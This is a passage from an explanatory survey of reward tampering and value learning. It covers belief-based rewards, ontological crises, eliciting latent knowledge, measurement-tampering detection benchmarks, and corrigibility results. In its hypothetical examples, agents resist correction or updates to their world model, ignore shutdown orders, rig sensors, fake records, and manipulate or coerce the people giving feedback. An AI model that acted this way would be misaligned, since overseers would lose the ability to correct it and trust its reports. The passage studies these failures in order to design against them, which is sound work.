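If the pictures were permanent, then once the agent had covered all four tiles in its view, it would see four diamonds at every later step, whatever happened on the board. A model could predict all of those observations perfectly by storing only that the pictures were there, without the real positions. It might still track the real positions, for example because it had learned general rules about how pushed objects move, but its training would no longer favor doing so. The model might then contain no information about the real diamonds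 for a reward function to use.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial remedy of giving reward only when the agent's beliefs make it clear that the task is complete. An unverified success then earns no reward, so the agent would keep its lens clear and go to look at the diamond. This also gives it a reason to keep its sensors working in tasks where Hibbard's argument gives only a weak one. The remedy cannot help if no possible observation would reveal the result, as when a robot has to clear a gas that none of its sensors can detect.

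### A belief in two codes

Even if the model represents the diamond correctly, the reward function has to interpret that representation. A belief state may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network, and the reward function receives only the numbers.

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the world is in state 1 or state 2. One predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose that state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and that the reward function simply returns the first number. It then gives these rewards:

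| Belief | Code in the old model | Reward | Code in the new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the diamond is in place | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure the diamond is missing | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

With the old model, the agent fetches the diamond. After it switches to the new model, it removes the diamond, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed. The agent is time-inconsistent, just as it would be if someone had rewritten its reward function.

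Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent with a fixed implemented reward function and a private predictive model, just as their earlier result required a private reward function. They again distinguish TI-considering from TI-ignoring planners, both of which score every predicted future with the belief states of their current model.

For the TI-considering planner, a path runs from its action to a later reward through the next predictive model, $\Theta^{\text{PM}}_2$:

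$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\text{PM}}_2 \to A_2 \to B_3 \to R_3$$

$B_3$ is the belief state that the present model would assign at step 3. The planner foresees that the new model would lead it to remove the diamond, and its present model and reward function give that future a low score. According to Claim 8 in the paper, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. If the reward function could change too, the agent could instead accept the update and adjust the reward function to match, here by making it read the second number.

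The agent may also resist a good update to its world model, even one that doesn't change the code. It judges its later actions by its present model, so a mistake in that model can make a correct action look harmful. For example, if the model wrongly represents a safe bridge as broken, the agent expects a better-informed successor to try to cross it and end up in the river.

The TI-ignoring planner assumes that its present model will keep choosing its actions. Designers also have to make it assume that its later selves will not use their new models as evidence about the world. Together, these assumptions remove every path from its action through a later model to its reward, so by Claim 9 it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. It will let engineers retrain the model, but after the update in the table it will clear out the diamond until somebody corrects the reward function. After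 each retraining, engineers therefore have to check that the reward function still reads the model correctly.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may seek out situations that produce belief states that the reward function scores incorrectly. They count this as gaming the reward function, since the sensors and the model still work properly. Because the TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper with its model, the relation between world states and belief states stays stable, and they regard the belief states as interpretable at least in principle. Working out how to interpret them is a separate problem that is still largely unsolved for learned networks.

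### A corridor with a fifth square

An update may also replace the concepts in which the designers stated the goal. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It might then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses this example to introduce the idea of an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. The agent can't use its goal to make plans until it has translated the goal into the new ontology.

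An agent that values only its raw observations avoids the crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same. de Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that stands for the world. He tries to translate the utility function instead.

For each state in the new model, a mapping $\phi$ gives the probabilities that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. A second mapping, $\psi$, goes from the old model to the new. de Blanc looks for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. In his notation, $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The aim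 he describes amounts to minimizing

$$\sum_x \big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The expression $\psi T_0^x \phi$ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of the action there, and translates the result back. A good pair of mappings makes such indirect predictions agree with direct ones.

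de Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the mapping below. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

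| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the translation, de Blanc's goal becomes standing at the right end of the longer corridor, which is the intuitive answer. The answer is less obvious for a goal in the middle, where the agent gets half the utility for standing on a square that its old model did not contain.

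The right end is an easy case because it has its own observation. Suppose instead the old model had a single state for "diamond on the pedestal", and the new one has separate states for a diamond and a glass copy that looks and behaves almost the same. A mapping that matches states by appearance and behaviour would probably translate both into the old diamond state, so the agent would value the glass as much as the diamond. The old model doesn't determine whether that is acceptable, because it has no separate state for the glass copy.

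de Blanc called his method ad hoc and too expensive for large models, and hoped that others would improve on it. Stuart Armstrong later described a broader problem, which he called model splintering. As Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explain, a model designed for one range of situations may no longer work as intended in another. The Alignment Research Center, a research organization, took up the translation problem for learned networks. In its 2021 announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to "ontology identification".

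### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault full of machinery to protect a diamond. A learned predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show next from its recent images and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video scores well. The actions may be too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look perfect.

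If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. The problem is extracting this information. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A reward function trained to read belief states needs the same ability.

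The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people are sure of the answers, in the hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, the predictor may record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond among the points and reports which description fits.

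The *human simulator* infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe. It gives the same answers as the direct translator wherever people can see what happened. When tampering is undetectable, it reports that the diamond is safe, because a viewer would conclude that it is.

If people never make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator and the translator have the same training error, so the data cannot favour either. Even one mistake favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Adding more cameras helps only as long as the planner can't fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method that they showed could produce the human simulator. A network might still learn the translator in practice, since it already has to work out what is going on.

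They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The clearest theoretical result on why it is hard came later, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which restates the problem in causal influence diagrams. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it. Their feedback then cannot depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from that variable to the utility used to train the agent.

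One of their examples shows that feedback can help a lot when an independent check exists. An AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. It learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If a different station provides the observations used to check its answers, a capable agent will stop repeating the false reading and instead estimate the wind from the other measurements and what it knows about wind in general.

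No station measures sunshine in this example, so nobody can check answers about it in the same way. An agent can earn full reward either by reporting its own best estimate or by giving the answer that evaluators would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. If a strategy treats all agents that perform optimally in every situation as equally good, it may select one that simulates the evaluation.

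The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that examine the network's internal states as well as its answers, and most of the experiments use such methods.

### Detecting fake diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into a test for real networks. In its diamond dataset, each example is a short computer program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" then run several commands. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock that is just as hard remains, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine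 and the description, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

The training data has 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 10% are fake positives like the one above and 40% are real positives. The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself without showing it the correct answers on untrusted examples. They score a detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

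A method called *probing for evidence of tamper* relies on failed tampering attempts. Sometimes only one or two of the measurements are positive, which suggests interference. The researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state, to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They then use it on examples where all the measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering leaves similar traces.

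This method did well on the diamonds and was the best on a second dataset of stories written by GPT-4, in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes fakes its bank records instead. On a third dataset, where the detector had to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, no method improved much on simple baselines. Roger and colleagues note that this dataset and a fourth, about edited texts, contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering.

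When Daniels and colleagues reran the first two tests in 2025, probing for evidence of tamper scored higher than in the original study:

| Dataset | Original AUROC (2023) | Rerun AUROC (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Generated stories | 0.86 | 0.961 |

They averaged their results over eight random seeds. They suspect that small differences in how the networks were trained explain the gap, but did not confirm this. They warn against comparing the two studies directly.

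Their own method, ACE, needs no measurements from the untrusted examples. It trains two classifiers to give the correct answers on the trusted set. It then finds the untrusted examples where the classifiers are already most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently. If all goes well, one classifier tracks the measurements and the other tracks the diamond. The researchers can tell which is which because nobody in this dataset tampers while the diamond is safe. When the classifiers disagree, the one that predicts no diamond should therefore be the one tracking the diamond.

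ACE came within one percentage point of the probe on the diamond dataset and well above the baselines on the stories. Unlike the probe, it could in principle catch an agent skilled enough never to leave a failed attempt behind. But it needs an estimate of how often the two concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10%, close to the true rate of fakes in the data, but a developer would not normally know that rate. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about some irrelevant feature.

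Even with a detector whose AUROC is 0.985, a planner that compares many plans can choose one that tampers. If it compares one honest plan with a hundred tampering plans, all typical of the test data, an average of 1.5 tampering plans will rank above the honest one, and the planner picks the highest-ranked plan. A planner that searches thousands of plans could also find types of tampering that the dataset doesn't contain. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering commands by hand, so the benchmark doesn't test a detector against an agent that is optimizing against that detector.

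In the post announcing the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guessed that tampering detection was the most important and tractable kind of latent-knowledge problem. A commenter on LessWrong objected that for most of the important tasks people want from advanced AI, nobody can build the robust, redundant measurements the approach requires. Two of the benchmark's datasets partly support the objection, since the methods did worse where several measurements gave no clear signs of failed tampering.

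The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more general approach that does not depend on such signs. The approach uses examples without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted images show a diamond, then tests whether that reason also explains a new prediction. If the images show a diamond for some other reason, people should investigate before trusting the plan.

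Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested similar detectors on language models that make systematic mistakes under certain conditions. The detectors flagged internal states that differed substantially from those in the training examples. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may already be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

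### When the answer is inside but does not come out

Some researchers use linear probes to try to read what a language model represents, while others train a second network to describe the model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an alternate persona within the same model, and this persona can draw on those states directly.

These methods help only if the network contains the fact but fails to report it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*) measured how often both conditions hold in a controlled setting. They asked a model with 600 million parameters whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, but the correct answer was no for half of them, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of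 0.96, even for types of argument that were missing from the probe's training data.

Most of this apparent hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. Before a language model answers, it gives each possible word a score. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without any access to internal states. The model always answered yes because its "yes" score was consistently too high. Villuri and colleagues raised its accuracy to 81% by subtracting a constant. With a model of eight billion parameters, applying one fitted threshold to the score difference gave 94%.

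In a second task, the model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. For short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the score difference 0.59, so the internal states held some information that the answer did not. For long paths, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. The model had mostly failed to work out where the ant was, and no elicitation method could recover a position it had never computed. A world model that no longer represents the real diamonds has the same problem.

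Villuri and colleagues also cast doubt on earlier evidence for hidden knowledge. When models wrote free-form answers, a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. But the researchers tested only small models, and their questions did not involve falsified sensors.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to tampering. The researchers changed part of a model's answer while it was still writing, then watched how it continued. In all 19 models, surprisal rose after the change, meaning the models assigned lower probabilities to the words that followed. Almost none reported that anything had interfered. Most often the answer went off course, and sometimes the model repaired it without comment. When a model mentioned the oddity, it blamed something innocent, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.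 Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. The rise in surprisal is weaker evidence than a successful probe would be, because a model can assign a word a low probability without representing why it is there.

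## Letting people correct the reward function without the agent steering the correction

A TI-considering planner with a wrong reward function resists correction, while a TI-ignoring planner accepts correction but won't make even a small effort to seek it. Designers would prefer an agent that tries to learn the right reward function. Such an agent has to treat what people say and do as evidence about the function, so it can tamper in a new way, by influencing what they say and do.

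### Easy and hard wireheading

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, an agent that predicts the reward it will receive has an incentive to hack whatever supplies that reward. Scoring plans with the current utility function solves this. The hard problem arises when that function refers to something outside the agent, such as how much a person likes a plan. Designers have to define this somehow, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Keeping the function fixed doesn't help, because the agent can satisfy "do what the person wants" by changing what the person wants.

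Tom Everitt has matched the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard problem to feedback tampering. Since feedback tampering is a kind of reward function tampering, the easy problem is best understood as directly rewriting the function. Everitt thinks input tampering fits neither category.

Feedback tampering can be subtle. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that learns its values by asking questions. It could get the answers it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or phrasing a question a certain way. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the feedback channel and answer its own questions.

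### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and learns about it as it acts. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $U$ ranges over the candidate utility functions, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability of each one given all the evidence in the complete history $h$. The designers specify what counts as evidence. The agent judges each possible future by the mixture of utility functions that the evidence in that future would support.

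*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why the weights should come from the future and not the present. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check which before it sets off. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking lowers the score by 0.1. The drone's present mixture of functions values delivery to either place at 0.5, so a plan that includes checking scores only 0.4. Dewey's formula uses the evidence the drone would have in each future. If the drone checks, that evidence identifies the right destination, so the delivery is worth 1 and the plan scores 0.9.

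Armstrong makes the same point with an example borrowed from a comedy sketch. An agent is evenly split between a function that values cake and one that values death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 under the function that values it. It can also ask which function is right before it acts.

| What the agent knows | How it scores futures | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
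|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer is equally likely | By its present mixture | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either answer is equally likely | By the mixture it will have | 2 | 1.5 |
| The answer will be "cake" | By the mixture it will have | 1 | 1.5 |

The first row shows an agent that avoids learning because it judges its better-informed successor by its present values. Dewey's weighting corrects this in the second row. In the last row, the agent has worked out that people will say "cake", but its rule counts only an answer it has heard, so it prefers to stay officially undecided and cause three deaths. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask and would accept a loss to do so.

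Dewey's formula permits this because the inner sum is a fixed function of the history. The agent has no reason to alter that function, but it may have good reason to bring about a history in which the evidence favours a candidate utility function that is easy to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would raise the agent's expected utility.

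Armstrong's remedy is a condition on the rule for evidence, called conservation of expected ethics:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{later}}(u) \mid a\big] = P_{\text{now}}(u) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$P(u)$ is the agent's probability that $u$ is the correct utility function. An answer can still move this from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the average over possible answers must equal its current value. So an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already believe that the utility function favoring cake is correct.

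The condition has a loophole. Suppose the agent is unsure whether it should make cakes or something else. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will learn which is which before it acts. If it hears nothing about which is right, it makes three of the easy one, for an expected reward of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard one is right, it makes one of those, for a reward of 1. The agent would therefore rather not hear this, even though its average belief that cakes are right is 0.5 either way. To rule this out, Armstrong requires the equality to hold given any further fact, such as that cakes are easy to make.

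### Learning that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed these ideas into general definitions. In their main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and learns which career to value by asking one parent, whose answer determines the child's reward function. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1.

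A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h_n$. It is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from learning facts about the environment $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments, and $\eta$ assigns the correct reward function to each one. The agent's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function $\eta$ assigns to that environment.

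A weaker property is being unriggable, which means that the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The child's situation can fall on either side of both lines, depending on what the parents will say:

- If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals which career is right.
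- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a reward function by picking a parent.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each career has a 50% chance whoever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable. In the world where the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certainly right and asking the father makes medicine certainly right, so that world does not fix an answer.

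An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function rewards it if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each function still has a 50% chance of being selected, but the agent makes the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

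A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that loses reward whichever reward function is correct. In the example of the parents who are sure to disagree, the child could be fined 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. But asking the father would give 10 instead of 9 by the banker's function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of loss after some relabelling of its reward functions.

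They also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart may need strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. An uninfluenceable process therefore guarantees that the agent can't steer what it learns, but the designers still have to make sure it learns what people meant.

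### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter applied Armstrong's condition to an agent that people teach with ordinary rewards. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward $r$ as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$ over states of the world. It has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is its prediction of the reward it will observe in state $s$. $C(u)$ is its belief about utility functions, which implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that an honest reward in that state would be $r$. The value of an action is

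$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

Treating reward as evidence about utility does not remove the incentive to tamper with the sensor if the agent assumes every reward is accurate. After receiving $r$, such an agent concludes that the state has utility $r$, so $V(a)$ still equals expected reward.

The improvement comes from limiting the agent to actions for which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$, for every reward and every state that might result. If the agent fixes its sensor at 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 with certainty, while $C$ normally gives it a lower probability, so the action is out of bounds. Among the permitted actions, the average effect of the reward on the agent's beliefs is zero, and the value reduces to

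$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward has dropped out. The agent still learns from the rewards that arrive, but it can't plan to receive convenient ones.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions. The correct one gives −1 for losing, the other gives +1, and both give 0 for the neutral position. The agent rightly believes the correct function is twice as likely as the other.

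| Position | Sensor | Value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Honest | 0 | Yes |
| Lost | Honest | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lost | Fixed at 1 | 1 | No |

The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor, because it would take a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that losing is good. The restricted agent can't do this because $C$ gives that reward a probability of only one third, so the agent keeps the neutral position.

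The method is attractive because designers don't have to list the ways a sensor could be rigged. But they need $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor is not rigged. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out $C$ from the agent's predictions in a few states where the sensor is known not to be rigged. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reward maximizer always chose a rigged sensor in this model. Under most settings, the restricted agent could only choose states where the sensor was not rigged.

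The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the extension to longer runs was left open. Exact equality is also hard to achieve with learned predictions, which are never exactly right. The method also assumes that an honest reward equals the true utility of the state, so if the person giving rewards makes a mistake, the agent learns it.

### Asking the user about rocks and diamonds

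Everitt and colleagues describe a more direct approach, in which the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function itself:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

It doesn't know $\Theta_*$, but it has a probability for each possible value and updates these with Bayes' rule when the user provides data $D$:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D_{t+1}) \propto P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)\, P(\Theta_*)$$

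The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of the data if $\Theta_*$ were what the user wanted. The best-known design of this type is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects whatever the user wants, here diamonds. It gains nothing by stepping on the tiles that hold the reward settings, because a setting the agent flipped itself is no evidence of what the user wants, as long as the likelihood accounts for who flipped it.

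Suppose the direct learner has ten steps, and putting either a rock or a diamond in place takes two, leaving eight rewarded steps. Visiting the user first to ask which one they want takes another two, leaving six. Each rewarded step is worth +1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one. If the agent is evenly split, fetching either object without asking is worth 0 on average, and asking first is worth 6. If it is 80% sure that the user wants rocks, fetching a rock without asking is worth 8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.8, so it still asks. It stops asking only when it is more than 87.5% sure. A TI-ignoring planner would never make the detour, because under its current reward function the detour only loses two rewarded steps. Unlike that planner, the direct learner also has a reason, while it is unsure, not to crush a diamond to clear a path for a rock.

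### What people would have written in the envelope

Suppose someone instructs an agent to maximize the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence that function. If the instruction instead refers to the function that will be there in an hour, the agent can write it itself. Armstrong and colleagues point out a third version, the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would otherwise have written.

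The general design uses a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which the designers choose so that it has little effect on people. The agent optimizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \tilde{\Theta}_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state it really brings about and $\tilde{\Theta}_t$ is the reward function people would have given it by then if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ instead. This can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one.

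In the rocks and diamonds example, suppose $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user sets the reward function can predict that, under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, the user would have set the reward to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. It therefore collects diamonds and ignores the tiles that would change the actual reward settings.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the design on a small board containing the two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The safe policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. The researchers trained each agent a thousand times with Q-learning.

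| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
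| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agents already know what the parents will say. The standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted, or avoids both parents so it doesn't hear one, while the counterfactual agent acts on its prediction.

The design doesn't require specifying a likelihood, because the agent can learn from experience how people set reward functions. This works only if people would behave by the same rules under the safe policy as they do in reality. The agent may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. For example, a user who sees the agent break a vase might add a penalty for breakages. If the agent had stood still, the user would never have thought of the penalty, so the agent disregards it. Both this design and direct learning can take a lot of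 computation.

### Judging the future by people's present values

Hibbard's approach separates when people live from when they are asked for their opinion. In his book, he imagines an AI that operates on a person's brain so that the person is always satisfied. If the AI scores that future by asking the person in it, the score will be very high.

Hibbard adds a third history to his two-input utility function. As before, the agent uses the model $q_m$, learned from the history so far, $h_m$, to evaluate a longer history, $h'$. The third history, $h_x$, fixes the moment from which it takes people's values:

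$$u(h_m, h_x, h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_m)\, \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} u_d(h_x)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

$D$ is a set of people, $z'$ is a detailed course of events that fits $h'$, and $h_d(z')$ is what person $d$ experiences in it. $u_d(h_x)$ is how person $d$ values experiences at the time of $h_x$. To estimate it, the agent takes its model of the person at that time, lets the modelled person explore a simulation of the future that they can see and hear, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings.

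The agent sets $h_x$ to $h_m$, so it scores every future by people's present values. If a person would rate life after the surgery at 1 once they had had it, but would rate it at 0.05 today, the surgery scores 0.05. This is current-reward-function optimization with people's values in place of the settings $\Theta_k$. Hibbard also fixes the set $D$ at the present, so that the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. He counts the dead as 0 because leaving out unhappy people who died would raise the average.

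Hibbard did not want the agent to follow today's values forever, and asked whether anyone would want the world run by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore defines the agent so that it relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, and never decides whether an update is worthwhile. But the agent can still influence what people will value by the next update. If it foresees that their new values will change its own later actions, as a TI-considering planner would, it has a reason to keep people's values as they are. The design also needs a model of every person good enough to interview, which requires a great deal of surveillance, and Hibbard himself calls the proposal collectivist and intrusive.

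### Pressing the user for answers

Direct and counterfactual learners still have an incentive to influence feedback, but only to learn more from it. Everitt and colleagues prove this under versions of the three conditions for current-reward-function planners. For direct learning, the conditions apply to the user's data instead of the reward function. The data then affect rewards only through the agent's own actions, so, as with the fitness tracker, the agent can gain from influencing the data only by making them more informative. The counterfactual learner's incentive is to learn more about the reward function people would have given it.

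Designers usually want this, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. In the ten-step example, the evenly split agent expects a reward of 0 without an answer and 6 with one, so it would give up any amount of reward below 6 to get an answer. The user's distress would lower the agent's expected reward only if the reward functions under consideration penalize it, and functions that depend only on rocks and diamonds don't. Being uninfluenceable prevents the agent from choosing the answer but doesn't limit how hard it presses for one.

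The counterfactual learner has somewhat less reason to use force, because what people say under pressure may reveal little about what they would have said if left alone. It might prefer to find that out in other ways, such as by reading their private letters.

### When the agent explains the correction away

A direct learner follows a correction because it treats the correction as evidence. If its assumptions about that evidence are wrong, it may have no reason to follow the correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect.

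In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a second action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's preference and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the person knows $\theta$, and they can recommend an action to the machine. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the machine calculates the second action's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the machine would then choose the second action whatever the person revealed about $\theta$.

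In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case gave the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats the order as more information about $\theta$ and carries on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the order, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the states where the order works, it does, and the average is negative again.

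Earlier theorems showing that value learners have good reason to follow instructions assumed that the machine's model of the person was right. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed. One proposed safeguard makes the machine obey for a trial period, and keep obeying afterward if it predicted the person's choices badly. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts perfectly that the person will take the action with that label, so it no longer has to obey after the trial, and it then takes the bad action every time.

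Designers can't rely on data to fix the likelihood, since nobody observes the intended reward function directly. Demski describes a system that learns what counts as building a bridge from human-labelled examples. The hypothesis "whatever people labelled as a bridge in this training set" fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept, and more labelled examples can't rule it out.

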